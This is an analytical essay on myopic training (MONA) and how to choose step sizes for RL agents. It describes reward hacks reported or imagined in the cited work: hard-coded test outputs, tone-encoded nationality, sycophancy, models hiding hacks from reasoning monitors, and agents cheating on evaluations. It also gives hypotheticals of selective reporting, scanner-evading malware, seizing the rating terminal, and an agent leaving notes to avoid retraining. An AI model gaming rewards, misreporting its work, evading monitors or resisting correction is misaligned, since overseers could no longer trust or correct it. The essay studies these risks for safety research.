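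The advantage also depends on what the overseer judges. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish an overseer who asks "could I finish the task from here?" from one who asks how useful the action will be if the agent continues. The first, more cautious overseer gives option B in the table only 0.3, because they would not know what to do next. The second may give it up to 1.0 if they realise that the agent could exploit B's position. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the question about the agent will often be the right one, because it lets the agent learn plans that the overseer can understand but could not carry out. The agent may also work at a speed and scale that no person can match, which makes new strategies possible even when each step is easy to understand.

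A commenter under the blog post sorted tasks by how hard it is to judge ideas compared with producing them. MONA might match the best agents trained with ordinary RL on tasks where good ideas are obvious once someone has stated them. It may fall behind where judging is hard but still easier than producing, because the agent learns to please the overseer. If judging is even harder than producing, the agent adds nothing to what the overseer could do alone. On this view, how much capability short steps lose varies greatly between kinds of work, and a longer step helps most where an idea's merit becomes visible only after someone has tried it.

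The experiments offer some evidence that a MONA agent can surpass its overseer. When another commenter asked whether the overseer model could simply choose the actions itself, a co-author answered that true performance rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks, so the trained agents did better than the same model without training. In the loan task, the agent and its monitor began as the same model, but the agent was also rewarded for correct decisions. That reward came from the data, not the overseer, and may account for most of the improvement. In the coding task, the agent was weaker than its overseer from the start because it had been instructed to program badly.

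Short steps may also make training more efficient. Lindner reported that in some experiments, MONA agents found good first steps sooner because they were rewarded for them directly, and then explored further from better positions. He cautioned that the efficiency question is far from settled, and that collecting approvals may use more resources than short steps save.

Lindner and his co-authors do not claim that MONA can match the best result ordinary RL could achieve with a correct reward. Lindner aims for an agent well above human level that could, for instance, automate AI alignment research, without many of the risks. Testing this requires tuning both MONA and ordinary RL for performance on tasks chosen for reasons other than their reward hacks. Farquhar and colleagues tried more realistic settings early in the project but found it very hard to get any multi-step RL to work on language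 models. By the time they published, they expected such comparisons to be more feasible, but the core team had moved on to other work.

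## Reward hacking that fits inside one step

A longer step lets an agent learn plans that its overseer would not have thought of, because training reinforces each action in the step according to the step's outcome. For the same reason, it also lets the agent learn reward hacks that fit inside the step. Farquhar and colleagues write in their blog post that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make its plan look as good as possible, and to use its one step to get as high a reward as it can by any available means. Myopic training removes only the incentives that come from rewards after the step.

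With the invented scores for the coding task, MONA favours thorough tests by 0.005 when the agent writes the tests and the program in separate steps. If the agent wrote both in a single step, with the same scoring, the totals would be 0.695 for thorough tests and 1.090 for trivial ones, so MONA would favour the trivial tests, as ordinary RL does.

Merging the steps does help the overseer in one way, because it lets them see the tests and the program together. Ten copies of one test look more suspicious next to a program that returns a constant. If the overseer notices and deducts more than 0.395, the agent no longer gains from the hack. But this requires the overseer to recognise the hack, whereas with separate steps they only had to find trivial tests slightly worse than thorough ones.

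In the discussion of Christiano's 2014 proposal, a commenter compared Arthur to a one-step-horizon version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward perfectly. Christiano replied that such an agent would try to seize control of its reward only if it could succeed within a single time step.

The commenter replied that it may be unclear when a step ends. Suppose Arthur's action cuts the connection to the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings. Arthur then gains access to the terminal, taking as long as it needs, and enters the highest rating itself. If the system accepts this as the rating for the original action, the whole takeover counts as one step. Christiano suggested preventing such attacks by making actions too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. But if a developer limits each action to ten seconds and records its rating an hour later, the agent still has an hour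 to influence that rating.

### An eight-call hack

Suppose a hack needs eight consecutive tool calls and each step holds $n$ calls. The hack can begin at any of $n$ positions in the step, and it fits if at least seven calls remain after the first. If it begins at random, the probability that it fits is

$$P(n) = \max\Big(0, \frac{n-7}{n}\Big).$$

| Calls per step | Chance that the hack fits |
|---|---|
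| 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.83 |
| 90 (a quarter of an hour in the eight-hour task) | 0.92 |
| 360 (an hour in the eight-hour task) | 0.98 |

Training can teach the agent to begin a hack early enough to finish it within one step. Suppose there are ten calls per step and the agent tries the hack once in every thousand steps, at a random position. A step boundary at first interrupts 70% of these attempts. Those that begin in the first three calls finish in time and earn a high reward, so training makes them more likely. Later attempts earn nothing extra. After enough updates, the agent begins the hack early in the step and nearly always completes it. The same can happen at $n = 8$, although only one starting position works and the table puts the chance of completing a randomly timed hack at only 0.13.

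To time the hack, the agent has to know where it is in the step, which it might learn from a new prompt at the boundary or by counting its calls. A developer could hide the boundaries and place them unpredictably, so that every attempt has the chance $P(n)$ in the table of fitting inside one step. If a completed hack gains $G$ and each attempt loses $c$, the agent's average gain per attempt is $P(n)\,G - c$. With $G = 1$, $c = 0.05$ and eight calls per step, this is 0.075, so the hack is still worth attempting. Hiding the boundaries removes the incentive only if $c is large enough or attempts rarely fit inside one step.

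The number of calls a hack takes also depends on the agent. If the agent doesn't need to see the result of one command before it writes the next, it can put all eight into a script and run it with a single call. An agent that predicts the results well needs fewer calls than one that has to check them, so the same hack may take eight calls for one model and two for its successor.

The shortest hack that the overseer would miss limits the step size. Suppose a task allows a three-call hack that the overseer would spot at once, and two hacks, of eight and thirty calls, that the overseer would miss. The three-call hack fits in a short step, but the overseer would give it a low reward, so training discourages it. The eight-call hack limits steps to seven calls. If the overseer learned to recognise it, steps could grow to 29 calls. In practice, the developer doesn't know the length of a hack that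 nobody has noticed.

### Hard-coded answers

Single-step hacking occurred in the MONA coding experiment, where the agent sometimes used the second step to write a program that checked for each test's input and returned the expected output instead of solving the problem. This works however good the tests are, because the agent can see them when it writes the program. Lindner told Filan that it happened more often under ordinary RL than under MONA, though he did not know why. He also said that MONA was not meant to prevent it.

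The researchers discouraged this hack with the length penalty of 0.002 per character. Suppose each special case takes 35 characters, and a program with ten of them passes all its tests for a reward of 1. The penalty is 0.70, which leaves a net reward of 0.30. A genuine solution of 150 characters that also passes every test has a net reward of 0.70, so the agent does better by solving the problem.

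The penalty fails with other numbers. If the agent's honest attempt has the same length but passes only half the tests, it earns 0.20, less than the hard-coded program. If a correct solution needs 600 characters, it earns −0.20, and the penalty pushes the agent towards hard-coding. The penalty suited short problems that the agent could learn to solve.

Someone also had to know about the hack to choose the remedy. Anyone who read this short program could see its ten special cases. Finding one special case among several thousand lines that an agent wrote in an hour would be harder for a developer.

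### Answers that persuade the rater

An AI can be sycophantic in a single sentence of agreement, without tools or a long plan, so this hack fits into the shortest step that a person could sensibly rate. Filan asked how long an AI would need to corrupt its oversight, and remarked that for hacks like sycophancy the answer is "not very long".

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured a related effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with RLHF on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing these people but not at solving the tasks. The share of wrong answers people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and about 18 for the programs. Some wrong programs passed the simple tests people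 tried, and the training also made programs harder to read.

These results come from older models, and the raters had little time. More time or better tools might have helped the raters. But each answer was a single response with a single reward, so MONA would have trained the same behaviour.

One proposed remedy for sycophancy conflicts with MONA. Liang and colleagues (2025) suggested showing raters a simulated outcome of the chatbot's advice before they rate it, so that they are less likely to reward advice that sounds good but turns out badly. Farquhar and colleagues object that this makes the reward depend on outcomes, which can bring back multi-step hacks. They prefer to base approval on the overseer's judgment alone and to address single-step hacks by improving that judgment, for instance with AI assistance.

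Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain its action before the overseer approves it. This could help the overseer see the value of an unusual plan, but they warn that it can also make single-step hacking more likely. Training also optimizes the explanation, so a false explanation that persuades the overseer earns the same approval as a true one.

### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Coding agents that work alone for a long time often receive one score for the whole run. The whole run is then a single step, so any hack they carry out during it fits inside that step.

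METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, described many such hacks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 hacked the scoring in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that human experts work on for up to eight hours. On another set of mostly software tasks, the rate was 0.7%. METR suspected that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because agents could read the whole scoring function there. If so, the opportunity to hack can matter as much as the length of the run.

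In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied hacks that arose during training. In programming tasks, a model learned to make the tests end early or skip their checks, so that it passed without solving the problem. A monitor caught 60% of the hacks when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the model's reasoning. When the researchers penalized the model for reasoning that revealed a hack, it learned to hack without mentioning it. An overseer who judges a whole run can therefore catch many hacks, but training on the overseer's verdict may teach the model to hide them.

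Newer models still cheat. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. According to METR's investigation, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, apparently to understand how the evaluation scored them.

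These are mostly observations of trained models during evaluations, and none compares step sizes. They show that hacks of the evaluation can fit into runs of the length developers already use, but not how much shorter the runs would have to be to exclude such hacks.

### What a more capable agent fits into the same step

A step size that was short for one model may be long for the next. METR's 50% time horizon gives a rough idea of how quickly this changes. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

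Suppose a hack would take a skilled person an hour and is about as difficult as METR's tasks of that length. An agent like GPT-4 would rarely complete it, however long its steps were, but an agent like GPT-5 would complete it more than half the time if the step were long enough. A developer who tested hour-long steps with the GPT-4-like agent and found no such hack would therefore learn little about the GPT-5-like agent.

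Agents may also work faster than people. If an agent works ten times as fast as a skilled person, it can do ten hours of human work in a one-hour step. A limit in minutes therefore allows more work as agents get faster. A limit in tokens or tool calls avoids this problem, but a better model may still achieve more with each token or call.

Training can also teach hacks much longer than the agent's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. If the agent completes a hack in 1% of its attempts, 10,000 attempts provide 100 successes for training to reinforce, and the agent may then complete the hack much more often. The choice of step size should therefore depend on the length of the longest hack the agent occasionally completes during training, rather than on its 50% horizon.

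METR's figures are an uncertain guide to either. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's January figures implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but later estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at about four months. Even at the slower rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year.

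METR's tasks also differ from hacks, because METR scores whether an agent completes an assigned task, while a hack has to earn a high reward and escape the overseer's notice. Hiding the hack may take extra work, which would make it harder than an ordinary task of the same length. But a hack can also be a shortcut, since changing a score may take minutes when doing the task properly takes a day. An agent may therefore be able to hack a task it cannot yet complete honestly.

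### Whether single-step hacks are easier to detect and less harmful

Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step hacks to be easier to detect, mainly because an agent has fewer options in one action than over many. Lindner described this to Filan as a smaller "attack surface". He argued that, if the step size is fixed, an agent has far more ways to trick its overseer in ten steps than in one.

This comparison doesn't apply when a developer lengthens the step. If an agent has ten sensible options at each tool call, there are ten billion possible sequences over ten calls, whether the calls are separate steps or merged into one. After the merger, a hack spread over those calls counts as single-step, but the overseer has just as many possibilities to consider.

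Selective reporting shows how an overseer could miss a hack in a long step. Suppose that in the eight-hour research task, the two image classifiers are equally good, but the agent earns more for finding a clear difference. Each comparison takes three minutes and has a 5% chance of showing a misleading difference. An hour-long step has room for twenty comparisons. If they are independent, the chance that at least one shows a difference is

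$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Suppose an agent with a one-hour step runs twenty three-minute comparisons between methods that don't actually differ. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 0.64. The agent can report that comparison and leave out the rest. In a quarter-hour step, it can make only five comparisons, and the chance falls to 0.23. An overseer who reads the full log could find the discarded comparisons, but one who relies on the agent's report would see only one sound experiment with a clear result. With three-minute steps, each comparison would get its own reward, so the agent could not collect one reward for the best of twenty.

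Farquhar and colleagues argue that a developer can limit harm by choosing steps short enough to limit each one's effect on the world. They also argue that rewarding long-term outcomes encourages agents to pursue subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or resisting correction, whereas single-step hacks are more likely to produce useless behaviour. Lindner told Filan that he is significantly more worried about multi-step hacks, which he expects to be more severe and much harder to fix.

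The hard-coded programs fit this description, because they passed the tests and were otherwise worthless. But the argument assumes that the developer keeps the steps short. If a step lasts a day, computing power or access that the agent gains in the first hour can raise its reward in the last hour, so training can reward the same subgoals within one step. Short steps don't always limit harm either, because a single tool call can transfer money or delete the only copy of a file.

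Farquhar and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that shows how much depends on where the steps end. The agent has to make a profit using a computer, and it discovers it can extort money by emailing malicious software. A simple monitor that scans outgoing code would probably catch this. But if ordinary RL trains the agent against the monitor, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

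They expect a MONA agent not to learn this, because the overseer would see no benefit in compressing the code. That holds if the agent compresses the code in one step and sends it in another. If both happen in the same step, the scanner's result is part of that step's reward, and training favours compression whenever it avoids the penalty. If the step is long enough for the victims to pay, the money also counts towards the agent's reward. The hack then takes only one step, but it is useful and not easy to detect.

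A developer who discovers such a hack can try to remove it by changing the reward, as the researchers did with the length penalty. Farquhar and colleagues say this requires the overseer to notice the bad behaviour, and the designers to find a change that stops it without breaking the agent and to be able to replace the agent before it does serious damage. The coding experiment met these conditions because the programs were short and ran in a test environment. An agent that works on real computers may have done irreversible damage by the time the overseer first reads the log of an hour-long step.

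## How long-range plans can survive short steps

If a hack fits inside one step, a developer can shorten the steps until a boundary separates the preparation from the payoff. With $h = 1$, the payoff no longer reinforces the preparation. But some plans survive however short the steps are. The overseer's approval of the preparation can depend on later results, or the overseer can approve of the preparation for reasons unrelated to the hack. An agent may also have goals that its training never rewarded and pursue them across many steps.

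### Six ways to construct approval

Under MONA, the agent has no incentive to control what happens after its step if nothing after the step affects the approval. An overseer will be tempted to break this condition, because the easiest way to judge a step is to see how it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They expect approval that depends more on outcomes to produce higher measured reward, some of which may come from hacks.

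| Source of the approval | When preparing a hack earns approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | When the preparation would help the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | When the overseer sees a benefit in the preparation |
| A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the forecast | When the predictor foresees the payoff, even if the overseer never learns how it comes about |
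| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | When the overseer would complete the hack without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | When the hack works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer repeats the calculations of ordinary RL | Whenever ordinary RL would reward it |

In the main experiments, the overseer predicted how useful each action would be if the agent continued. No experiment compared all six constructions, and finding the best balance between safety and creativity is left to future work.

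Letting an honest person finish the task can be unsafe, even though that person won't carry out the hack. In the coding task, suppose that the approval for a set of tests is the code reward an honest programmer earns with them. The programmer's solution passes 90% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, and loses 0.3 for length, so the approval is 0.6 for thorough tests and 0.7 for trivial ones. Adding the invented test rewards from before, 0.095 and 0.090, gives totals of 0.695 and 0.790. The agent learns to write trivial tests, although the programmer wrote the same honest solution both times. If the agent finishes the task itself in a simulator, the totals are 0.695 and 1.090, as under ordinary RL.

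In general, if a policy $\pi_0$ finishes the task after action $a_i$, the approval is

$$r^A(s_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} r(s_j,\pi_0(s_j))\Big].$$

Each approval depends on everything up to step $T$, because the sum runs to the end of the task wherever the step boundaries are. Halving the step size does not change this, but it doubles the number of times $\pi_0$ has to finish the task.

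A developer could stop the continuation early. If a step lasts $L$ and the overseer then observes for a time $w$, the agent has an incentive to shape events over a period of $L + w$. With ten-second steps and an hour of observation, that period is 3,610 seconds. Cutting the steps to five seconds reduces it only to 3,605 seconds, so the developer would have to shorten the observation to reduce it much.

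### A frozen model brings the loan hack back

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by letting a frozen model finish the task, because the agent cannot train it to cooperate if it does not learn. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, where the agent rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and someone then decides from the rewritten text. They trained agents with MONA and compared two sources of approval for the text: a language model's rating of it, and the reward for a loan decision that a frozen model made from it.

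With the frozen model, the agents quickly learned to encode nationality in the tone of the text. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the decisions changed. The multi-step hack had returned even though the training was fully myopic.

A transcript from an agent trained with ordinary RL shows an example of such encoding. The applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, which in this dataset always meant "accept", the agent wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When it described her as English, the agent wrote that she had very little disposable income, which needed careful consideration. In other cases, the agent made an applicant look worse by pointing out that the application included no credit history.

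Readers can respond to tone without knowing a code. Text that would make almost any reader more favourable has the same effect on a frozen model, so the agent doesn't need a partner who has learned the hack. The incentive is also large. If a frozen model otherwise decides by cash flow alone, and the tone corrects a third of its errors, the average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

Smaller steps would not have helped. Even if the agent had written one sentence at a time, and the frozen model had completed the text and decided after each sentence, every slanted sentence would still have earned more approval than a neutral one.

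### Approval in hindsight

A milder form of outcome dependence came up in 2020, when the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published an essay against myopic training and Shah answered him in the comments. Ngo objected that an overseer who must judge an action immediately has to predict its effects. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary RL developer can withhold the reward until the reply shows whether the email was any good. Under myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email as soon as the agent sends it.

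Shah replied that the overseer could watch the whole run first and then approve each action separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia". Training still credits each action only with its own approval, but that approval reflects what actually happened in the run.

Ngo thought this would make evaluation easier but would bring manipulation back. Suppose ten actions together mislead the overseer into thinking that the resulting position is excellent. Looking back, the overseer approves all ten, and training reinforces them. Ordinary RL would have done much the same by passing one large reward back from the end. The overseer now assigns the credit instead, but makes the same kind of mistake. Shah accepted that a developer who worries about manipulation over $N$ actions shouldn't let the agent take $N$ actions before the overseer judges them.

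Shah later advised showing the overseer the page that loads after a click. This allows much less hindsight, because the overseer gives approval before the agent acts again, so the agent's later actions can't make the click look better. If the overseer waited for one more action, the agent could earn approval for the click by using it to set up that action.

The advice works only if the environment responds quickly. A single click can start a script that runs for an hour or a team of subagents. The "immediate" result then contains an hour of consequences, and the agent has an incentive to shape all of them. In such cases, the developer should limit how long a response may take as well as how much the agent does.

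Overseers can also cope with mistakes without judging earlier steps in hindsight. Shah illustrates this with an agent that books a restaurant table, an example from Farquhar and colleagues' blog discussion. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu". The agent should then go back and click on "Book". The overseer can see the history, so they should approve this and not approve "Menu" again. The agent wastes a few steps but still books the table.

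### Foreseeing the result but not the means

Forecasts can make approval for an earlier step depend on later rewards, even if nobody observes the outcome. Suppose the overseer in the loan task sets up a prediction market, where traders bet on the reward the agent's decision will earn, and uses the market's forecast as approval. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without mentioning that the behaviour is unintended. If traders expect a reward of 0.4 after a neutral text and 0.9 after a slanted one, the slanted text gets 0.5 more approval.

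A market pays traders to find whatever raises the reward, so they may find hacks that the overseer would have missed. Lindner told Filan that a market might still work if the traders, like the overseer, were all unaware of the hack, but could fail if some of them saw it. A research team can cause the same problem if it reports only a number. If it also has to explain how the agent will achieve the result, the overseer has a chance to object.

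Filan described the general danger as an overseer who knows part of the plan but not all of it. An overseer who doesn't see that a preparation leads to a high reward has no reason to approve it, and one who understands the entire plan will reject it. But an overseer who correctly predicts the good result without seeing the objectionable means may approve. For instance, an agent might set up a company that the overseer rightly expects to make a profit, but the overseer might not foresee that the profit will come from misconduct.

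In another of his examples, an AI develops chemicals, one of which happens to be slightly toxic to the brain in a way that feels pleasant. The overseer imagines trying it, expects to feel good and approve of it, and therefore approves the work now. Training then favours slightly more toxic chemicals. Lindner had no argument against this story but questioned how likely such cases are. He also thought that overseers who saw a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it would become suspicious.

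Ngo's essay contains a similar case, which Filan also put to Lindner. An agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer wants a bestseller. The agent plans a book that includes pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book and is swayed by the imagined propaganda. Ngo anticipates the reply that no overseer could imagine the book in such detail. In that case, he argues, the overseer also cannot approve honest plans that depend on details, such as making the particular bolts a rocket will need months later.

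This dilemma seems too strict. An overseer can approve an order for bolts that meet a written specification without imagining each bolt, whereas propaganda can persuade only readers who see it in some detail. Ngo's case is more convincing if the overseer is a model that writes out the rest of the book before judging, but the approval then comes from a simulated outcome. Lindner conceded that a manipulative policy could be optimal under MONA but doubted that training would find it, because the argument starts with an agent that already plans to manipulate its overseer.

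Lindner also expects the middle level of knowledge to be rarer than either extreme, and he found it hard to think of convincing scenarios other than prediction markets. But people often learn that something works before they learn why. Suppose an overseer has read the results of 1,000 earlier runs and noticed that agents with write access to the results folder scored higher. The overseer then approves requests for write access, unaware that some of those agents edited their results. The outcomes of earlier runs have shaped this approval, even though nobody has looked at the outcome of the current run.

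Farquhar and colleagues rule out step rewards that developers work out backwards from outcomes. An experienced overseer's intuitions may also have been formed by seeing outcomes, and they are harder to exclude. Shorter steps don't solve this problem and may make it worse. When an agent's request for access to a folder is a step of its own, the overseer has to rely on what usually follows such requests. A longer step that includes the agent's first use of the folder lets the overseer see what the access was for.

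### Preparation that happens to look good

A hack can also span several steps when the approval is independent of outcomes, as long as the preparation earns a high reward in its own step. Strict grading in the coding task could have had this effect, because trivial tests are the easiest to get right. A myopic agent would then learn to write trivial tests for their own score, and in the next step it would learn that a very short, worthless program passes them. It would learn the whole hack without any training signal that connected the two steps.

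Farquhar and colleagues expect such accidents to be rare, because it is hard in the real world to find long-term strategies whose results look good but are undesirable. They think a myopic agent is highly unlikely to find and exploit one without explicit planning.

Another reason to expect less harm under MONA is that success doesn't reinforce the preparation. Suppose an agent makes a harmless-looking preparation in 1% of its runs and then exploits it. Under ordinary RL, each success makes the preparation more likely. Under MONA, training doesn't favour the preparation if the overseer rates it the same as the alternatives. But if the overseer rates it even slightly higher, training can make it the agent's usual behaviour, even if it leads to harm.

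The argument from rarity is strongest for unusual preparations, such as writing the same test ten times. It is weaker for preparations that also help with honest work, such as gaining access to more files, saving passwords or reserving extra computing power. A sensible overseer may approve all of these, and each makes some later hack easier.

Ngo made a related point about an overseer who wants an agent to collect berries. If the overseer approves whatever they expect to lead to more berries, they will also approve of the agent gaining power if power helps to collect them. Shah replied that the overseer would disapprove when they saw the agent trying to take over the world. That reply addresses the extreme case, but an overseer may have good reasons to grant a modest request for access.

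Another participant thought that a dangerous policy would require many nearly independent approvals to line up. Suppose a hack needs three preparatory steps, and each has a 10% chance of looking better to the overseer than the alternatives. If the judgments are independent, the chance that the overseer prefers all three steps is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand. Ngo denied that the judgments are independent, because the overseer judges every step by whether it will lead to the same outcome. If all three steps extend the agent's access and the overseer has a 10% chance of liking broad access, the chance that it prefers all three could be close to 10%.

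Shorter steps can make this kind of hack less likely or more likely. Dividing a preparation into more steps means that more pieces have to look good separately, so the overseer is less likely to approve all of them by accident if the judgments are independent. But the overseer may find a small piece harder to judge and approve it without much thought. Some preparations, such as changing a permission, take a single tool call, so shorter steps cannot divide them.

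The overseer gets another chance to stop the hack when the agent exploits its preparation. If the agent has innocently obtained write access and then edits its results, an overseer who notices the edit can give that step a low reward. The hack survives only if the overseer makes a mistake there too. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a path to a hack that looks best to people at every step.

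Lindner told Filan that they also looked for assumptions that would allow a proof. They could assume that a random policy rarely stumbles into a hack, but they found no set of assumptions they were really happy with. He considers it an open question whether overseers have systematic biases that favour preparations for hacks. He expects that they don't, and hopes that people will correct such biases when someone points them out. Since RLHF already resembles MONA, he thinks research on the biases of human raters in RLHF could help answer the question.

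### Why myopic training need not produce myopic thinking

An agent may also pursue a long-range plan because it wants to, even if no reward encouraged the plan. Ngo and Shah agreed in 2020 that myopic training is not particularly likely to produce an agent that thinks myopically. Understanding a long project helps an agent predict whether an overseer will approve a step in it, so the agent can become good at long-range planning even though each update uses only one step's reward.

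Ngo went further and argued that any myopic training setup has an ordinary RL counterpart that favours the same behaviour. Let $M(s,a)$ be the total reward for an action under myopic training, approval included. Then define a new reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An agent that maximizes the return from $R$ makes the same choices as a myopic agent that maximizes $M$.

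In the earlier example, option B prepares a hack. The myopic totals are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, and the best available total in the second step is 0.5 after A and 1.0 after B. With $\gamma = 1$, the new first-step rewards are $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ for A and $0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2$ for B. The returns are therefore $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$ for A and $-0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8$ for B. Ordinary RL also chooses A, because the new reward subtracts in advance the best total each action makes available in the second step.

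On this view, the safety comes from the overseer's judgments rather than the short horizon. Shah accepted that the conversion is possible but saw no reason to use it, because the overseer has already worked out how much credit each action deserves and the converted reward forces the agent to work it out again. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues don't contradict Ngo's result, because their ordinary RL agents maximized the sum of the step rewards without his correction.

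Shah's main argument for myopic training was that people's mistakes do less damage when they give approval than when they give an ordinary reward. A small error in a goal can reward an agent for seizing resources, whereas an approval-trained agent learns to seize them only if someone approves. In his example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles instead of racing, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Ngo replied that a person who noticed the same behaviour could penalize it in an ordinary reward. They mainly disagreed about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought they could if the overseer was more intelligent than the agent.

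Shah also conceded that if a developer wants an agent more powerful than its overseer, the result depends on how the agent generalizes from its training. Shah did not expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary RL, if at all, at producing the right generalization.

### Goals that extend beyond the step

Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers give a model a "character", the model may pursue hacks that its RL training doesn't directly encourage. In their blog post, they describe an agent that reasons about its goals and its own construction, then takes a single action that commits its future selves to those goals. The goals may differ from the reward because of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but leads to different behaviour in other situations. Farquhar and colleagues don't think this will necessarily happen but consider it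 a reasonable concern.

Suppose an agent wants to keep a capability after training ends. In one step, it saves a note for its later self on how to avoid an update that would remove the capability. If writing the note takes time away from useful work and lowers the step's approval, training discourages it. The gridworld agent that stopped hacking under MONA shows that training can remove an existing habit when other behaviour clearly earns more approval. But if the overseer overlooks the note, or the agent waits until after training to write it, training won't discourage this.

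Shorter steps limit how much an agent with a long-range goal can do before the next judgment, and they may expose a plan that needs many suspicious actions. But they don't change the agent's goal. A later step with the same goal can continue the plan without any reward from the earlier step, and leaving a note for that later step takes only one tool call.

Ngo applied a similar argument to tampering with the training process. He conceded that if an agent could raise its own feedback, ordinary RL would teach it to look for chances to do so, whereas myopic training would change its behaviour much less. But he thought basic precautions would make such tampering hard to discover by chance, so an agent that did it would already have wanted to. Later coding agents did discover some hacks during training, such as making tests end early. Those hacks changed the test results, not the training algorithm,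 but they suggest agents can learn at least simple forms of tampering from reward. Myopic training therefore addresses a real source of tampering, though not the one that worried Ngo most.

#### Approval that a later self can change

In the discussion of his 2014 proposal, Christiano described a stranger way for an agent's expectations to connect its steps. Suppose someone can still change the rating of today's action tomorrow. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, might expect a later version of himself to escape and give high ratings to the actions that helped. Those actions then have the highest expected rating today, so Arthur takes them, and his prediction comes true.

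Christiano illustrated a related problem with two actions, doing nothing and hacking the overseer, Hugh. Suppose Hugh normally rates doing nothing 1 and hacking 0, but would reverse these ratings if Arthur had hacked him. If Arthur thinks there is a probability $p$ that the ratings will come from a hacked Hugh, the expected ratings are

$$1-p \ \text{ for doing nothing and } \ p \ \text{ for hacking}.$$

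At $p = 0.1$, doing nothing has the higher expected rating, so Arthur does nothing and Hugh remains unhacked. At $p = 0.9$, Arthur hacks Hugh. Each belief leads Arthur to act in a way that makes it true, and the ratings alone don't determine which belief Arthur will have.

Christiano suggested keeping actions small and asking Hugh how he would rate an action if it had not happened. Small actions alone don't protect ratings that can still be changed. A developer can fix this by making each rating final before the agent acts again.

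#### Successive steps as generations

A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA to an economic model in which each generation maximizes its own welfare. A generation can predict what the next one will do without caring about that generation's welfare, so conflicts can arise, and one generation may want to restrict the next one's choices. A co-author agreed that the two are related. He hoped for little conflict because the overseer approves steps that help with long-term plans, but said it could arise if the overseer was bad enough.

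The comparison helps separate two problems. One step may leave a mess for the next if the overseer doesn't notice, simply because training gives it no credit for the next step's success. Shorter steps create more opportunities for this: the eight-hour research task has seven handovers with one-hour steps and 31 with quarter-hour steps. Restricting what later steps can do is different, because a MONA agent whose current approval is already fixed gains no reward from it. An agent that does this deliberately probably has a goal that extends beyond the step.

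#### Choosing between trained agents

Developers can also favour such goals without meaning to, when they choose which agent to release. Suppose a developer trains ten agents with MONA, and each has a 5% chance of acquiring a habit of multi-step hacking that the training doesn't remove. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one agent has the habit is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

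If the developer releases the agent with the highest total reward over whole tasks, and the hack raises that total, they will probably choose an agent that hacks. Their choice rewards the preparation for its later payoff, even though no single update did. Shortening the steps would not change this, because the developer compares the agents over whole tasks. Comparing them on a separate evaluation would help only if the hack didn't also raise their scores there.

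## How to choose the step size for a given agent and overseer

Shorter steps remove some hacks, leave others, and require the overseer to give more forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues offer two rules, which are to use the largest unit that the designers can evaluate accurately, and to keep the step safely smaller than one in which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. They expect the second rule to permit long steps for weak agents, but for strongly superhuman ones it may be "a strong constraint with uncertain size". Lindner gave Filan a third rule, to choose the largest step in which the developer doesn't think the model can cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't recover from.

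### Where the rules disagree

The rules often lead to the same choice, but some cases separate them.

| What the agent can do in one step | Accurate evaluation | No unacceptably dangerous effect | No catastrophe or unrecoverable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a customer's only backup with one command | Allowed, because the command is easy to judge | Too long | Allowed, if losing one backup is not a catastrophe |
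| Work for a week on a proof, on a sealed computer | Too long, if the overseer can't check the proof | Allowed | Allowed |
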